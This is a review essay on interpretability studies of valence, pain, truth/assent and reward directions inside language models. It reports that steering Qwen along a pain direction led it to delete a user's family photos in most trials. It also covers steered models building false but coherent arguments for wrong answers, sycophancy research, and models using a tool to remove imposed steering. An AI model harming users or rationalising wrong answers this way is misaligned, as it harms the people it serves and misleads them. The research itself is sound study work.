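Hollowell repeated the procedure with 205,200 new stories and a base model, which has had no training as an assistant. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller chat models and only nine stories per emotion. Each chat model read one set of stories it had written and one set the other had written.

| Study | Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
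|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B (base) | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |

The last two rows give the best result from any layer, so their figures are slightly inflated. Hollowell chose the layer in advance, and Claude's figure is well within the 95 percent interval for the valence correlation, 0.54 to 0.85. Valence therefore replicates well, and it doesn't depend on training a model to be an assistant. Arousal is less reliable. In Hollowell's model it correlated with the second component only in the later layers and only when the full list of emotions was used. In the two smaller models the correlation was at most 0.21 when the stories came from Apertus.

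Some of the valence structure is already in the vocabulary, because stories about joy use different words from stories about misery even if neither names the emotion. When Hollowell built the vectors from the embeddings alone, their correlation with human ratings was 0.48, which corresponds to 23 percent of the variance in the ratings (0.48²). The layers add a good deal to this, raising the figure to 52 percent at the chosen layer.

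Hollowell also ran the vectors on existing documents and chat logs. Emotions with similar vectors tended to be active on the same tokens. Across all 14,535 pairs of emotions, the similarity of the vectors and the similarity of their activity correlated at 0.907. This correlation is limited evidence, because if activations were spread evenly in every direction, the correlation between two projections would equal the cosine between the two directions, whatever the text was about. The vectors clearly do more than detect emotion words, since when a document contained the emotion's own word, the vector's highest activation fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time.

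The depth at which valence appears differs a lot between models. In Apertus-8B, the first component's correlation with valence was near zero in the first half of the network, then passed 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B, the correlation peaked by layer 16 of 42 and, on the stories from Apertus, fell to near zero by layer 18.

The correlation can fall like this even if the model still represents valence. If the emotions come to differ more in some other respect, as the surgeries and concerts differed more in topic than in value, the first component follows that difference instead. Van der Ben and colleagues found that the emotions kept roughly the same arrangement relative to each other throughout Gemma-4-E4B. The direction of valence also changed between layers, as it did for the axis that Jiang and colleagues built. When Apertus-8B processed its own stories, the cosine between any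 two layers' valence directions stayed between -0.49 and 0.49.

### Emotions or concepts of emotions

Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model shows "functional emotions", meaning patterns of expression and behaviour like those of a person under the influence of an emotion. They also recommend the more cautious reading that models represent emotion concepts and that these representations influence behaviour, which is not evidence that models feel emotions as people do. They add that this distinction may not matter for understanding what the model does.

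The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept the cautious reading but reject the term. Their first objection is that human emotions have no consistent signature in the brain. A meta-analysis of neuroimaging studies found no distinct region reliably active for fear or for anger, and activity varies between people and between occasions. They argue that a single consistent vector for fear therefore looks more like a learned concept of fear than like fear itself. However, each emotion vector is an average over 1,200 stories, so it would be a single vector no matter how much the stories differed. Researchers would have to measure how much Claude's representation of fear varies from story to story to find out whether it is more uniform than a person's.

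Goldenberg and Gross's second objection is that Claude's emotion representations only shift its output, as any other feature of the context would. In a person, fear also narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, and these changes last until the danger has passed. They are right that the study didn't demonstrate wider changes in Claude, but it didn't rule them out either. How much a model draws on each earlier token depends on its activations, so adding an emotion vector could change what it attends to.

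There is some evidence that the effects of valence steering can last after the steering stops. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, a model visits two places with meaningless names, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each. It writes a few sentences on every visit, then chooses which zone to continue in. In the strictest version, the model writes all the text without steering. The researchers then run that text through the model again, adding a positive or negative valence direction only during the visits to one zone, and switch the steering off before the choice. The words are the same in every condition, and only the model's stored results from processing them differ. More positive steering still made the model more likely to choose the steered zone. This effect was robust in five of the seven models.

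However, the model seems to have stored something like "this is a good place", which is closer to what a general evaluative axis should provide than to a mood or emotion. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, and steering changed the model's predictions equally for someone who had never been to either zone.

The researchers had copies of the OLMo-2-32B family from several stages of training. This effect was nearly absent in the base model and appeared mainly during direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of responses with one marked as better. The base model Hollowell studied already had a valence component without any such training. Models may therefore learn to represent valence from text and only later learn to use it to make choices.

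### A direction for pain

*The Pain Axis* examines the bad end of the supposed axis more closely, investigating whether models represent pain separately from other bad things. The researchers studied 25 models from five families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They wrote 200 sentences, half of which described pain in a broad sense: physical injury, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure or confusion. The other half were controls that each shared something with pain: fear, negative emotions such as anger and disgust, bad events, harmless bodily sensations, and plain statements.

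The researchers subtracted the controls' average activation from the pain sentences' average, then removed the main components of variation among the controls. In every model, the resulting direction distinguished pain from the controls in held-out sentences, with an AUC between 0.91 and 1.00. Descriptions of injuries that don't hurt scored below pain but above the other controls, so the direction partly tracks injury.

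By this recipe, the pain direction has an average cosine of only 0.21 with the direction for negative emotion and 0.12 with the direction for fear. When the researchers instead built all the directions by comparison with neutral sentences, the cosines rose to 0.77 and 0.58, so the low values are weaker evidence against a single bad pole than they appear.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose that every bad sentence adds the same component s, for badness, plus a component of its own: p for pain, e for negative emotion, f for fear and w for bad events. Harmless sensations add only b. All six components have length 1 and are at right angles. Compared with neutral sentences, pain is s + p and negative emotion is s + e, and their cosine is 0.5. But three of the five control groups are bad, so subtracting the average control removes three fifths of s and leaves

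0.4 s + p − 0.2 (e + f + w + b)

This direction has a cosine of only 0.12 with s + e, mostly because the method used to compute it removes what pain has in common with other bad things.

Pain still differs from general badness in more than intensity. The pain direction has a cosine of 0.77 with negative emotion, so its orthogonal component has 64 percent of its length (√(1 − 0.77²) = 0.64). The direction also still separates pain from fear and anger after the recipe has removed most of the shared part. This geometry is consistent with a common negative component plus more specific ones.

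### Harm to the model and harm to the user

The researchers then ran the models on 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted, threatened or gaslit the model. In others, the user described their own suffering, such as a bereavement or a kidney stone. The rest were ordinary requests and chat. The scores below are in standard deviations from the average of all 420.

| Direction | Harm aimed at the model | User's suffering | Neutral conversations |
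|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | +0.43 | −0.60 | −0.35 |
| Fear | +0.16 | +0.38 | −0.74 |
| Negative emotion | +0.23 | +0.29 | −0.79 |
| Sadness | +0.01 | +0.30 | −0.32 |

Scores for fear, sadness and negative emotion are higher in both kinds of bad conversation than in neutral ones, as expected for the bad end of a general axis. The pain score is higher only when the harm is aimed at the model. Conversations with users in physical pain had the lowest pain score of all 21 types, below casual chat.

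These two sets of conversations also differ in content, since one is mostly hostility and the other mostly misfortune. To separate the effect of the content from that of the target, the researchers rewrote some of the insults so that users aimed them at themselves ("I'm an idiot" instead of "You're an idiot"). This cut the pain score's rise above the neutral conversations by about half. The target therefore affects the score, though hostile wording may account for some of the remaining rise.

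The response may also be less about the model itself than it seems. Salvaggio (2026) suggests in *What the ‘AI Torture Chamber’ Debate Got Wrong About the Research* that the direction may encode the first-person position of whoever is about to speak. The researchers read the activations just before the model's reply, when an insult concerns the next speaker but the user's broken arm doesn't.

Later tests in *The Pain Axis* support this explanation. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the assistant delivered the insults and the user was about to reply, harm to the next speaker scored +0.46, almost the same as before. Giving the next speaker a different identity, such as Marie Curie or a talking teapot, made little difference. But when the lines were presented as dialogue between two characters in a book, the gap between harm and suffering in a typical model shrank to about a fifth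 of its previous size. The researchers consider the question unsettled, partly because they couldn't tell whether the models had really taken on the identities. If the explanation is right, the pain direction resembles Claude's vectors for the present speaker and provides as little evidence as they do about whether the model has a stake in the outcome.

### What steering towards pain changes

Steering along the pain direction made all 25 models produce distressed responses, even to mundane prompts such as one about putting a receipt in a drawer. The distress was mostly about worthlessness and failure, and rarely about the body. Salvaggio finds this unsurprising because the researchers' definition of pain included grief, humiliation and repeated failure. He compares the experiment to an earlier one in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and Claude answered as if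 it were the bridge.

The effect on choices is harder to explain as a change of vocabulary. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B to stop it from answering every question about its state with a denial. They then gave it two buttons, one that would delete the user's family photos and poems and one that would turn on a desk lamp. Without steering, the model never chose the deletion. It did so in 83 percent of trials when steered towards pain, compared with 10 percent for sadness, 7 percent for fear and 8 percent for random directions.

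The pain vector changed behaviour in this experiment, but the fear vector had no more effect than a random direction. This is evidence against a single bad pole that controls behaviour. The pain vector was made with the method that removes most of the shared badness, whereas the fear vector came from a comparison with neutral sentences and should have kept it. In the example above, a push of length 1 along the fear vector moves an activation 0.71 along s, and an equal push along the pain vector moves it only 0.35. If shared badness were responsible, the fear vector should have had the larger effect. The pain effect is fragile, however. At half the strength, most choices in the button experiments barely changed, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first.

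The deletions don't show that the steered model considers harm good, either. When the researchers asked which button would be better to press and which would be worse, the model answered both questions with the harmful one on 52 percent of prompts. It never called the harmful button better and the harmless one worse.

The first version of the study claimed that models would harm users to relieve their own pain, and this claim made headlines. The researchers have since dropped it. When the model could freely choose between a button described as relieving its pain and a switch connected to nothing, it chose the button in 56 percent of trials under pain steering, compared with 86 percent without steering.

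A more general negative direction does seem to produce something like avoidance. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, the researchers applied an unexplained "adjustment" to OLMo-2-32B and gave the model a tool to remove it. The model removed negative valence more often than random directions, and did so more often as the dose increased. *The Pain Axis* reports that, with the same procedure, the model removed the negative direction on 21 to 35 percent of turns, random directions on 7 to 9 percent and the pain direction on only 2 to 5 percent. These figures come from separate runs, so the comparison is rough. If it holds up, the general negative direction is a better candidate than the pain direction for the bad end of an evaluative axis. Evidence for the good end is weaker, because the model showed no tendency to add positive steering when it could.

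## Truth and agreement

Lu and colleagues claim that models represent both how good something is and whether a statement is true along the same direction, which they call the *valence-assent axis*. This claim is much broader than one about pleasant and unpleasant emotions. Their study is the strongest published case for a single axis, because it covers very different kinds of judgment and tests them by steering as well as by measurement.

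### Finding the valence-assent axis

The researchers built this axis from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's opinions on value statements, which they asked for in two formats. In one, the model answered A to support the statement or B to oppose it. In the other, it rated the statement from 0 (complete opposition) to 9 (complete support). At each of the model's 48 layers, they calculated the first principal component of each format's activations. The two components were most alike at layer 28, where their entries correlated at 0.761. The researchers used the A/B component from that layer as their axis. A statement's projection onto this axis correlates at 0.892 with the model's decision, while no other component's correlation reaches 0.3.

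The researchers then built two more axes from tasks with quite different content. For valence, the model labelled 80 words, such as "gain" and "loss", as positive or negative. For truth, it judged 100 statements about the alphabetical order of two letters as right or wrong. When they projected the activations from each task onto that task's own axis and onto the original one, the projections correlated at 0.964 for valence and 0.995 for truth. Simple sums, such as 1 + 2 = 4, gave a similar result (0.988).

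Steering along the axis also affected tasks not used to build it. The model rated news headlines as more positive when steered one way and more negative when steered the other. In the word-pair test, where the words followed a meaningless string of Xs, the effect of steering had a slope of 0.795 for 80 pairs such as "kind" and "cruel". For 20 neutral pairs such as "tea" and "coffee", the slope was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero.

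Lu and colleagues found a similar axis in all eight models they tested, which came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families and had 3 to 72 billion parameters. Steering changed opinions and headline ratings in every model. Unlike the effect on headlines, the effect on opinions is partly built into the method, because the researchers limited the steering strength to a range in which average support rose steadily.

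### Arguments that follow the verdict

The researchers also steered models that had to reason before answering. Steering Qwen2.5-14B away from the correct answer lowered its accuracy and changed its reasoning. The model often argued for the wrong answer from a false premise. For example, it defended putting "ice" before "house" by claiming that "i" comes before "h". When asked whether toads are frogs, it discussed their differences when steered towards "no" and their shared classification when steered towards "yes". On factual questions, stronger steering away from the truth made false but coherent arguments more common in all eight models.

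The same thing happened when the model wrote open-ended evaluations of 30 debatable claims. Steering changed both the argument and the conclusion, but it changed the conclusion more. When the model was steered most strongly towards opposition, 66.7 percent of its arguments were still sound, compared with 36.7 percent when it was steered most strongly towards support. The choice of claims may explain much of this gap, since the list included a flat Earth and immortality through cultivation, which are easier to oppose soundly than to support.

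Lu and colleagues conclude that the axis controls reasoning, and that models build a rationale to fit an evaluation they have already made. But a direction that represents only the answer could have a similar effect, because a model whose answer is already set to "no" could produce an argument for "no" without representing anything as bad. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes probes that read a model's yes-or-no answer before it starts to reason. Steering along the probes' directions flipped the final answer more often than steering at right angles to them, though steering at right angles still flipped up to about half of the answers.

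In one steered response from Qwen2.5-14B, the reasoning correctly puts "house" before "ice", but the final answer is that "ice" comes first. Steering changed the answer here without changing the reasoning, so at least some of its effect seems to be on the answer itself.

### Goodness or agreement

In every task that Lu and colleagues used to build an axis, the model had to give a verdict, and they read the activation just before the verdict.

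| Task | Verdict at the high end | Verdict at the low end |
|---|---|---|
| Opinions on statements | A, or 9 (support) | B, or 0 (oppose) |
| Valence of words | "Positive" | "Negative" |
| Alphabetical order and sums | "Right" | "Wrong" |

The axis may therefore represent something like "yes", or readiness to endorse, rather than goodness (the *answer-polarity objection*). Survey researchers have a similar worry about people. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) describes respondents' tendency to endorse an assertion whatever its content, which can make unrelated opinions appear connected.

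The controls rule out the simplest versions of the objection. The axis can't just represent the word "yes" or "support", because the model answered with letters. It can't just represent the letter A, because the main task used M and N and the ratings used numbers. The order of the options is also an unlikely explanation. The favourable option came first in most prompts, but the rating prompts described the unfavourable end first.

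However, A, M and 9 all stood for the favourable verdict, and the controls never separated that verdict from the goodness of the thing being judged. Suppose that an activation contains the sum

y a + g v

where a is a direction for agreement and v is a direction for value. The number y is +1 when the model endorses and −1 when it rejects, and g is +1 when the thing is good and −1 when it is bad. If y and g always match, the difference between the two groups is 2(a + v), and the data can't reveal how much of it comes from either part. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this kind of complete agreement between two labels perfect aliasing. To break it, researchers need questions such as "Is 'cruel' a negative word?", where the right answer is yes but the word is unpleasant, or statements that are true but grim, such as "Smoking causes lung cancer".

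The truth tasks don't separate agreement from goodness, because letters and sums are neither good nor bad. A direction that represents only agreement would explain the correlation of 0.995. Lu and colleagues' results also suggest that the axis follows agreement more than truth. In seven of the eight models, it predicted the model's answers about alphabetical order better than it predicted the correct answers. Gemma-2-9B was right 51 percent of the time, and the axis predicted its answers with an AUC of 1.000 and the correct answers with an AUC of 0.706.

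The choice between two words is better evidence for value because the model has no statement to endorse. But about 30 of the 80 valenced pairs differ mainly by a negative prefix, as in "fair" and "unfair", and others contain verdict words, such as "true" and "false". A direction for affirming and negating might shift those choices, and it would not affect the choice between "tea" and "coffee". It would not obviously favour "grateful" over "resentful". The published slope pools all 80 pairs, so separate results for the pairs without a negative prefix or a verdict word would be more informative.

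### How close the directions are

Projections onto two vectors can be correlated even when the vectors point in different directions, so Lu and colleagues also compared the vectors themselves. Their supplement reports the correlation between the entries of each pair, which is close to their cosine similarity.

| Model | Valence: projections | Valence: directions | Truth: projections | Truth: directions |
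|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.991 | 0.617 | 0.999 | 0.804 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.873 | 0.327 | 0.947 | 0.521 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.992 | 0.684 | 0.989 | 0.660 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.985 | 0.555 | 0.741 | 0.382 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.993 | 0.677 | 0.950 | 0.511 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.964 | 0.556 | 0.995 | 0.640 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.861 | 0.473 | 0.994 | 0.526 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.950 | 0.595 | 0.988 | 0.606 |

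In Qwen2.5-14B, the opinion axis shares about 31 percent of its squared length with the valence axis (0.556²) and 41 percent with the truth axis (0.640²). This is far more than chance, but less than the near-identity that 0.964 and 0.995 suggest. However, the realistic ceiling is below 1, because opinions on the same kinds of statement gave directions that correlated at only 0.761 when the model answered in a different format. Against that ceiling, 0.640 is high for a task about the alphabet.

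If the opinion axis mainly represented goodness, it should be closer to the axis for the valence of words than to the axis for the truth of statements about alphabetical order. It is closer to valence in three of the eight models and closer to truth in the other five. This is only weak evidence that the axis represents agreement rather than goodness, because opinions and alphabetical order both involve judging whole statements. Lu and colleagues describe the axis as a control signal for assent and predict that it should matter little when a model has nothing to endorse or reject, as when it calculates 3 + 8.

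### Asking the opposite question

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether this kind of direction depends on how a model must express its verdict. In their main experiments, a model answered a question and then judged whether its answer was correct. They computed a direction as the difference between the mean activations for correct and incorrect answers, taken from the last layer just before the verdict.

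Swapping the meanings of A and B hardly changed how well the direction worked, but asking "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" lowered the AUC from 0.815 to 0.650. In similar tests with negated questions, the AUC was no better than guessing, at 0.504 for whether one statement follows from another and 0.480 for whether a response is safe. A direction can therefore pass the letter-swap control and still depend heavily on whether the favourable answer is "yes".

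The fall to 0.650 also suggests that the direction mixes the yes-or-no verdict with correctness. If it represented only the verdict, and the models answered the negated questions consistently, the AUC should have dropped to 1 − 0.815 = 0.185, whereas it should have stayed at 0.815 if the direction represented only correctness. The comparison is rough because the models were not fully consistent.

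To separate a model's judgment from whether it is about to say yes, Jang and colleagues then compared activations for the same question and answer under different instructions. The differences lay mostly in a small number of directions, typically eight. Removing these from the original direction raised the AUC for negated questions to 0.802 for correctness, 0.827 for logical consequence and 0.891 for safety. So these models encode a judgment that doesn't depend on whether they are about to say yes. The researchers also fitted the direction to a model's own verdicts. In cases where negation made the model contradict itself, the cleaned direction still predicted the answer to the original question with an AUC of 0.953.

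The depth at which the two separate matters for the valence-assent axis. Halfway through the layers, the uncleaned direction worked almost equally well for ordinary questions (0.786) and negated ones (0.783). By nine tenths of the way through, the figures were 0.813 and 0.632. Lu and colleagues took their axis from layer 28 of 48, about 58 percent of the way through, and Qwen2.5-14B was one of the models in both studies. At that depth, the axis may therefore have less to do with the coming "yes" than the objection supposes. (The two teams used different tasks and different ways of finding a direction, so this is an inference and not a direct test.)

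The objection still applies in a broader form, because a model that judges a proposed answer correct could be agreeing with that answer, however the question is worded. Jang and colleagues also studied correctness, logical consequence and safety separately, so their results don't establish that the cleaned judgments share a direction. Negating Lu and colleagues' prompts, adding some true but grim statements, and measuring at layer 28 would test both versions of the objection.

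### Truth and praise without a verdict

If a single axis represents truth whenever a model processes a statement, it should be present even when the prompt doesn't ask whether the statement is true. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained truth probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", with and without a preceding question about whether the statement was correct. For simple facts, the directions found with and without the question were almost at right angles, while those found with differently worded questions were closely aligned. Lu and colleagues' truth axis may therefore be specific to checking statements on request, rather than represent truth in general.

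Negation also caused errors in these probes, depending on the layer. In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on plain statements almost always scored false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, it worked for both kinds. Poulis and colleagues suggest that probes on early layers pick up surface features of the sentence, so researchers who use only one layer can mistake such a feature for truth.

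Some truth directions are fairly general. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes carried over well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, but failed on lies told to please the user and on lies told in settings that reverse the usual expectation of honesty. Agreement explains the transfer to ethics just as well as a link between truth and value would, because a model can endorse the statement "Torture is wrong" even though its subject is terrible.

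Studies of sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them too readily, can separate positive tone from agreement. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) independently varied whether a response praised the user and whether it agreed with the user's claim, such as "18 − 12 = 5". The direction for praise had a cosine similarity below 0.2 with the directions for agreeing with true claims and with false ones. In Qwen3-30B, steering along the praise direction changed the rate of praise by 9.3 percentage points on average across layers, and the rate of either kind of agreement by only about 0.4. The separation was less clean in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering changed praise by 38.8 points and agreement by up to 7.9.

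These results are evidence against a single axis that controls both warmth and agreement in ordinary conversation. They are weaker evidence against Lu and colleagues' narrower claim about judgments, because a model can compliment someone without evaluating anything. For example, a teacher who says "Great question, but no" is being pleasant while disagreeing.

### True statements and the preference probe

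Gilg and colleagues used a different method to find a connection between value and truth. They applied their preference probe, trained on models' choices between tasks, to 500 true and 500 false commonsense statements. Each statement appeared either in a request to say it or as an answer the researchers had already written for the model. They used only statements that both of their models had correctly judged true or false in all three attempts.

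True statements scored higher by about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma-3-27B and 1.27 in Qwen-3.5-122B. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the chance that a random true statement scores above a random false one is

Φ(d / √2)

where d is the difference in standard deviations. This gives 91 percent for Gemma and 82 percent for Qwen, which is striking for a probe that had no training on truth.

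The narrow form of the answer-polarity objection doesn't apply to this finding, because the link between preference and truth isn't just a side effect of asking the model for verdicts. The model didn't have to answer yes or no when the researchers recorded the activations, and the probe was trained on choices between tasks, not on verdicts about statements.

The broader objection still applies, because the probe may respond to how ready the model is to assert something. A request to say a false sentence is a task, and a model trained to be honest may prefer not to do it. Instructions to lie changed the scores as this explanation predicts. When the prompt described Gemma as a compulsive liar, the difference between true and false statements at the end of the user's message went from +1.9 to −1.84, so false statements scored higher. A measure of preference should also change this way if the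 liar prefers falsehoods.

Gilg and colleagues also trained a second probe to predict the same preferences from the output of a text encoder, a model that turns text into numbers but makes no choices between tasks. This probe separated true from false statements about as well as the original, and its scores also reversed when the prompt contained an instruction to lie. The content of the text may therefore be enough to produce much of the effect, a simpler explanation that requires no evaluation by the model that chooses.

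The probe could also be responding to the probability the model assigns to each statement. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, trained probes on pairs of wrong answers, labelled by which one the model rated more likely. These probes could still pick out correct answers to science and safety questions. The researchers also trained probes to recognise correct answers, using questions where the model favoured a wrong one. Those probes did worse than a simple baseline in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. Gilg and colleagues kept only facts their models had learned, so the true statements were mostly also the ones the models would rate as likely.

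Comparing true statements about good and bad outcomes would help separate these explanations from a representation of goodness. If a model treats the claims that a vaccine works and that an earthquake killed thousands as equally probable, it should be about equally likely to assert either one, but only the first is good news.

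## Reward and progress towards a goal

A model working on a long problem can better decide whether to continue or try something else if it can estimate whether its attempt is succeeding. Correct answers usually help an attempt succeed, so a direction that responds to them might represent progress instead of truth or agreement. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding and punishing its actions, has an exact measure of progress called the value function.

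### What a value function measures

A reward is what the system receives at one step, while value is the total reward it can expect from now on. In a state s,

V(s) = expected total of r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9 and the only prospect is a 50 percent chance of a reward of 10 at the third step, the value is 0.5 × 0.81 × 10 = 4.05. Value also depends on how the system behaves, so the same state is worth more to a skilled player than to a beginner.

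Suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, with no discounting. The value of a position is then the probability of winning from it. A blunder lowers the value immediately, even though the program gets no reward until the game ends. Jiang and colleagues use "value" in roughly this sense.

To choose a move, a player has to compare the values of the positions that each move leads to. Knowing that the current position has a value of 0.7 isn't enough. A direction inside a model could likewise represent how well things are going without representing the value of each available option, and then the model couldn't use it as a common scale for choosing between them.

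### A maze of neutral emoji

Most of what developers reward or punish in a language model, such as a helpful answer or an insult, already has good or bad associations. In *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov tried to study reward without those associations. They trained several models to walk through a maze in which every tile was an emoji for an office object. A ruler brought a reward, a card index brought a punishment, and a receipt brought a very small penalty. The researchers call these tiles Gold, Mold and Path, but the models never saw those names. According to Williams, the prompt gave the model its position and the four neighbouring tiles, and the model replied with a compass direction.

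After training, the researchers averaged the activations for moves that ended on Gold and subtracted the average for other moves. They did the same for Mold. The two resulting vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions, as expected if reward and punishment are opposite ends of one axis. Because the emoji might have had faint associations before training, the researchers also trained models with the rewarded and punished emoji swapped. The effects reappeared, which means they came from the rewards and not from those associations.

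Han told a reader of the study that the comparison groups included moves that ended on Path mainly to make the test of opposition meaningful. With only the Gold and Mold groups, the test would always find opposition, because Gold minus Mold is exactly the reverse of Mold minus Gold.

Adding Path makes the test informative, but it remains a fairly easy one. Let G, M and P be the average activations for the three kinds of move. If both groups in each comparison count equally, the vectors are

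v_Gold = G − (M + P) / 2

v_Mold = M − (G + P) / 2

The cosine between the two vectors would be −0.5 even if Gold and Mold were not opposites and the Gold, Mold and Path averages were equally far apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle. Subtracting only the Path average from each is a harder test, because the same triangle would then produce a cosine of +0.5. Han reported that the opposition also held in this test, and that the Path average lay somewhere between the other two, though the three formed more of a triangle than a straight line.

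Even then, the choice of comparison can affect the cosine. For example, if G were at (1, 0), M at (−1, 0) and P at (0, 0.5), the cosine would be −0.95 by the original method and −0.60 if only P were subtracted. The evidence for opposition is therefore good, but the first cosine makes the three groups look closer to lying on one line than they are.

### Effects outside the maze

The researchers then steered models with these vectors on tasks unrelated to the maze. Steering towards Mold had four effects, and steering towards Gold had the opposite ones:

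- The model gave more negative answers to questions about its own state and about the emoji, according to another model that rated their sentiment.
- It interrupted sound reasoning with loops of self-doubt, repeatedly announcing mistakes and starting the calculation again.
- When asked whether its answer to a factual question was correct, it gave "True" a lower probability relative to "False".
- It refused more requests.

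The axis also responds to success on other tasks. Projections were higher when models answered maths and general-knowledge questions correctly, even among answers given with similar confidence. The maths result is weaker evidence because, as Williams explains, the researchers told the model whether it was right and recorded the activation immediately afterwards, so a direction that only distinguished praise from criticism would also do well.

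All four steering effects also appeared when the researchers added vectors from the trained models to models that had never trained on the maze, including one with no training beyond text prediction. By contrast, vectors computed from an untrained model's own activations in the maze showed little connection with emotion concepts. These findings are the basis for the claim that training recruits an existing axis. On this account, the models already had a direction that affected tone, doubt and refusal, and the training linked rulers to one end of it and card indexes to the other.

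The evidence for recruitment is strong, but what the recruited direction represents is less clear. Han and colleagues call it functional welfare, an estimate of how well or badly the system is doing relative to its goals, and do not claim that the model experiences anything. But the effects largely persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example outputs, so reward is not essential. Both methods teach a model which moves are right, so the direction may represent only whether a move is right or wrong, and not an estimate of future reward. A direction for "wrong" would also explain the loops of self-doubt and the lower probability of "True".

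A value function should give intermediate scores to intermediate prospects. The same reader asked whether the projection rises with the total reward collected along a route, and Han didn't yet know. The reader also asked whether the trained model regards itself as seeking Gold. Han thought the model probably doesn't "like" the emoji outside the maze, but said the results were unclear and the team hadn't studied the question rigorously.

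### Whether the welfare axis guides choices

Han and colleagues compare their axis to the common currency that neuroscientists have proposed for the brain. Williams objects that a common currency needs a use as well as a scale, and distinguishes two possible uses. For example, someone choosing a restaurant might compare how good each option seems now, or might avoid one because they learned from a bad meal there.

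There is little evidence that the model uses the welfare axis to compare options or to learn. To compare options at a junction, it would need separate values for north, east, south and west, and the study doesn't report any. The researchers took their vectors from the point where the model names its move, so the vectors may represent only the expected outcome of that move. The training algorithm changes the model's weights using a reward calculated outside the model, so the model doesn't need to represent the reward internally to learn from it.

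Williams does allow for a simpler kind of choice, in which the axis represents the value of continuing compared with doing something else, and the model changes course whenever that relative value falls below a threshold. This would explain why steering towards Mold makes a model restart its calculations. The maze can't test the idea, because every tile turns into Mold after the model visits it, so going back to try another route is never worthwhile.

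### The hidden-rule game

Jiang and colleagues looked for the same kind of quantity without training a model on rewards. They derived their axis from the game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule. They used 50 rules, 15 about form (e.g. include a semicolon) and 35 about content (e.g. mention a musical instrument). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the player's part, with the player discovering the rule at a paragraph the researchers had chosen at random, because letting a model play freely would have given messy results. Qwen3-8B, the model under study, only read the finished conversations.

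At each layer, the axis is the mean activation on high-value words minus the mean activation on low-value words. In "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it", the words after the dash count as high value and the words before it as low value. To score a new text, the researchers calculated the cosine between the axis and each token's activation, then averaged the cosines, so the activations' lengths don't affect the score.

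On 25 new rules, the axis from layers 21 and 22 distinguished words that came after the rule was met from words that came before, with an AUC above 0.95, so it doesn't depend on dashes or musical instruments. However, for both new and old rules, the high-value words always come later in the paragraph than the low-value words, so a direction that represented only position could also score well.

The words that the direction makes more likely are inconclusive evidence of what it represents. Jiang and colleagues describe many of the top 30 as positive encouragement, and the list includes Chinese expressions for "bonus points" and "figure out a way". But the top two mean "other issues" and "omission", and several others mean "again", "further" or "next time", which could just be ways to continue a text. The tests on other tasks are therefore more important than the AUC of 0.95.

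### Maths and code

The researchers tested Qwen3-8B on 455 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. After each solution, they asked the model 100 times whether its answer was correct and used the share of "yes" answers as its confidence. Projections onto the axis just before the reply separated confident cases from unconfident ones with an AUC above 0.75. This is evidence that the axis tracks the model's confidence in its answer, which can differ from the answer's actual chance of being correct.

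They also generated ten solutions to each problem and searched them for phrases such as "Wait" and "Actually", which often mark a change of approach. The 1,584 solutions with such a phrase had lower projections than the 2,966 without one, and the projection dropped sharply just before the model changed approach. The researchers compared the two groups within the same 500-token stretches, so position in the text can't easily explain the difference between them.

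Steering had the expected effects. Steering towards high value made the model more likely to predict that a partial solution would succeed and less likely to backtrack. It also made the model less likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the solution would be incorrect, so the axis passes the check on negated questions that caused problems for some correctness directions. On programming problems, steering towards high value produced shorter code with fewer comments, while steering towards low value produced rambling explanations.

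The results of the code tests are harder to explain if the projection estimates success. The researchers compared correct solutions to 225 programming problems with four altered versions of each: one with a logical bug, one with a syntax error, one with its lines shuffled, and one with its variable names reduced to single letters. The correct solutions had a higher average projection than every type of altered version. The gap was largest for shuffled lines (1.05 standard deviations), then shortened names (0.69), and was smaller for logical bugs and syntax errors.

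Shortening a variable's name doesn't stop a program from working, so if the axis measured only the likelihood of success, this change should have affected the projection far less than a bug. Jiang and colleagues suggest that bugs are harder to detect because the buggy code looks so similar to the original. This is plausible, but it means the projection depends heavily on how normal the code looks. A programmer might well feel less confident about a page of single-letter names, so the result fits confidence better than an accurate forecast.

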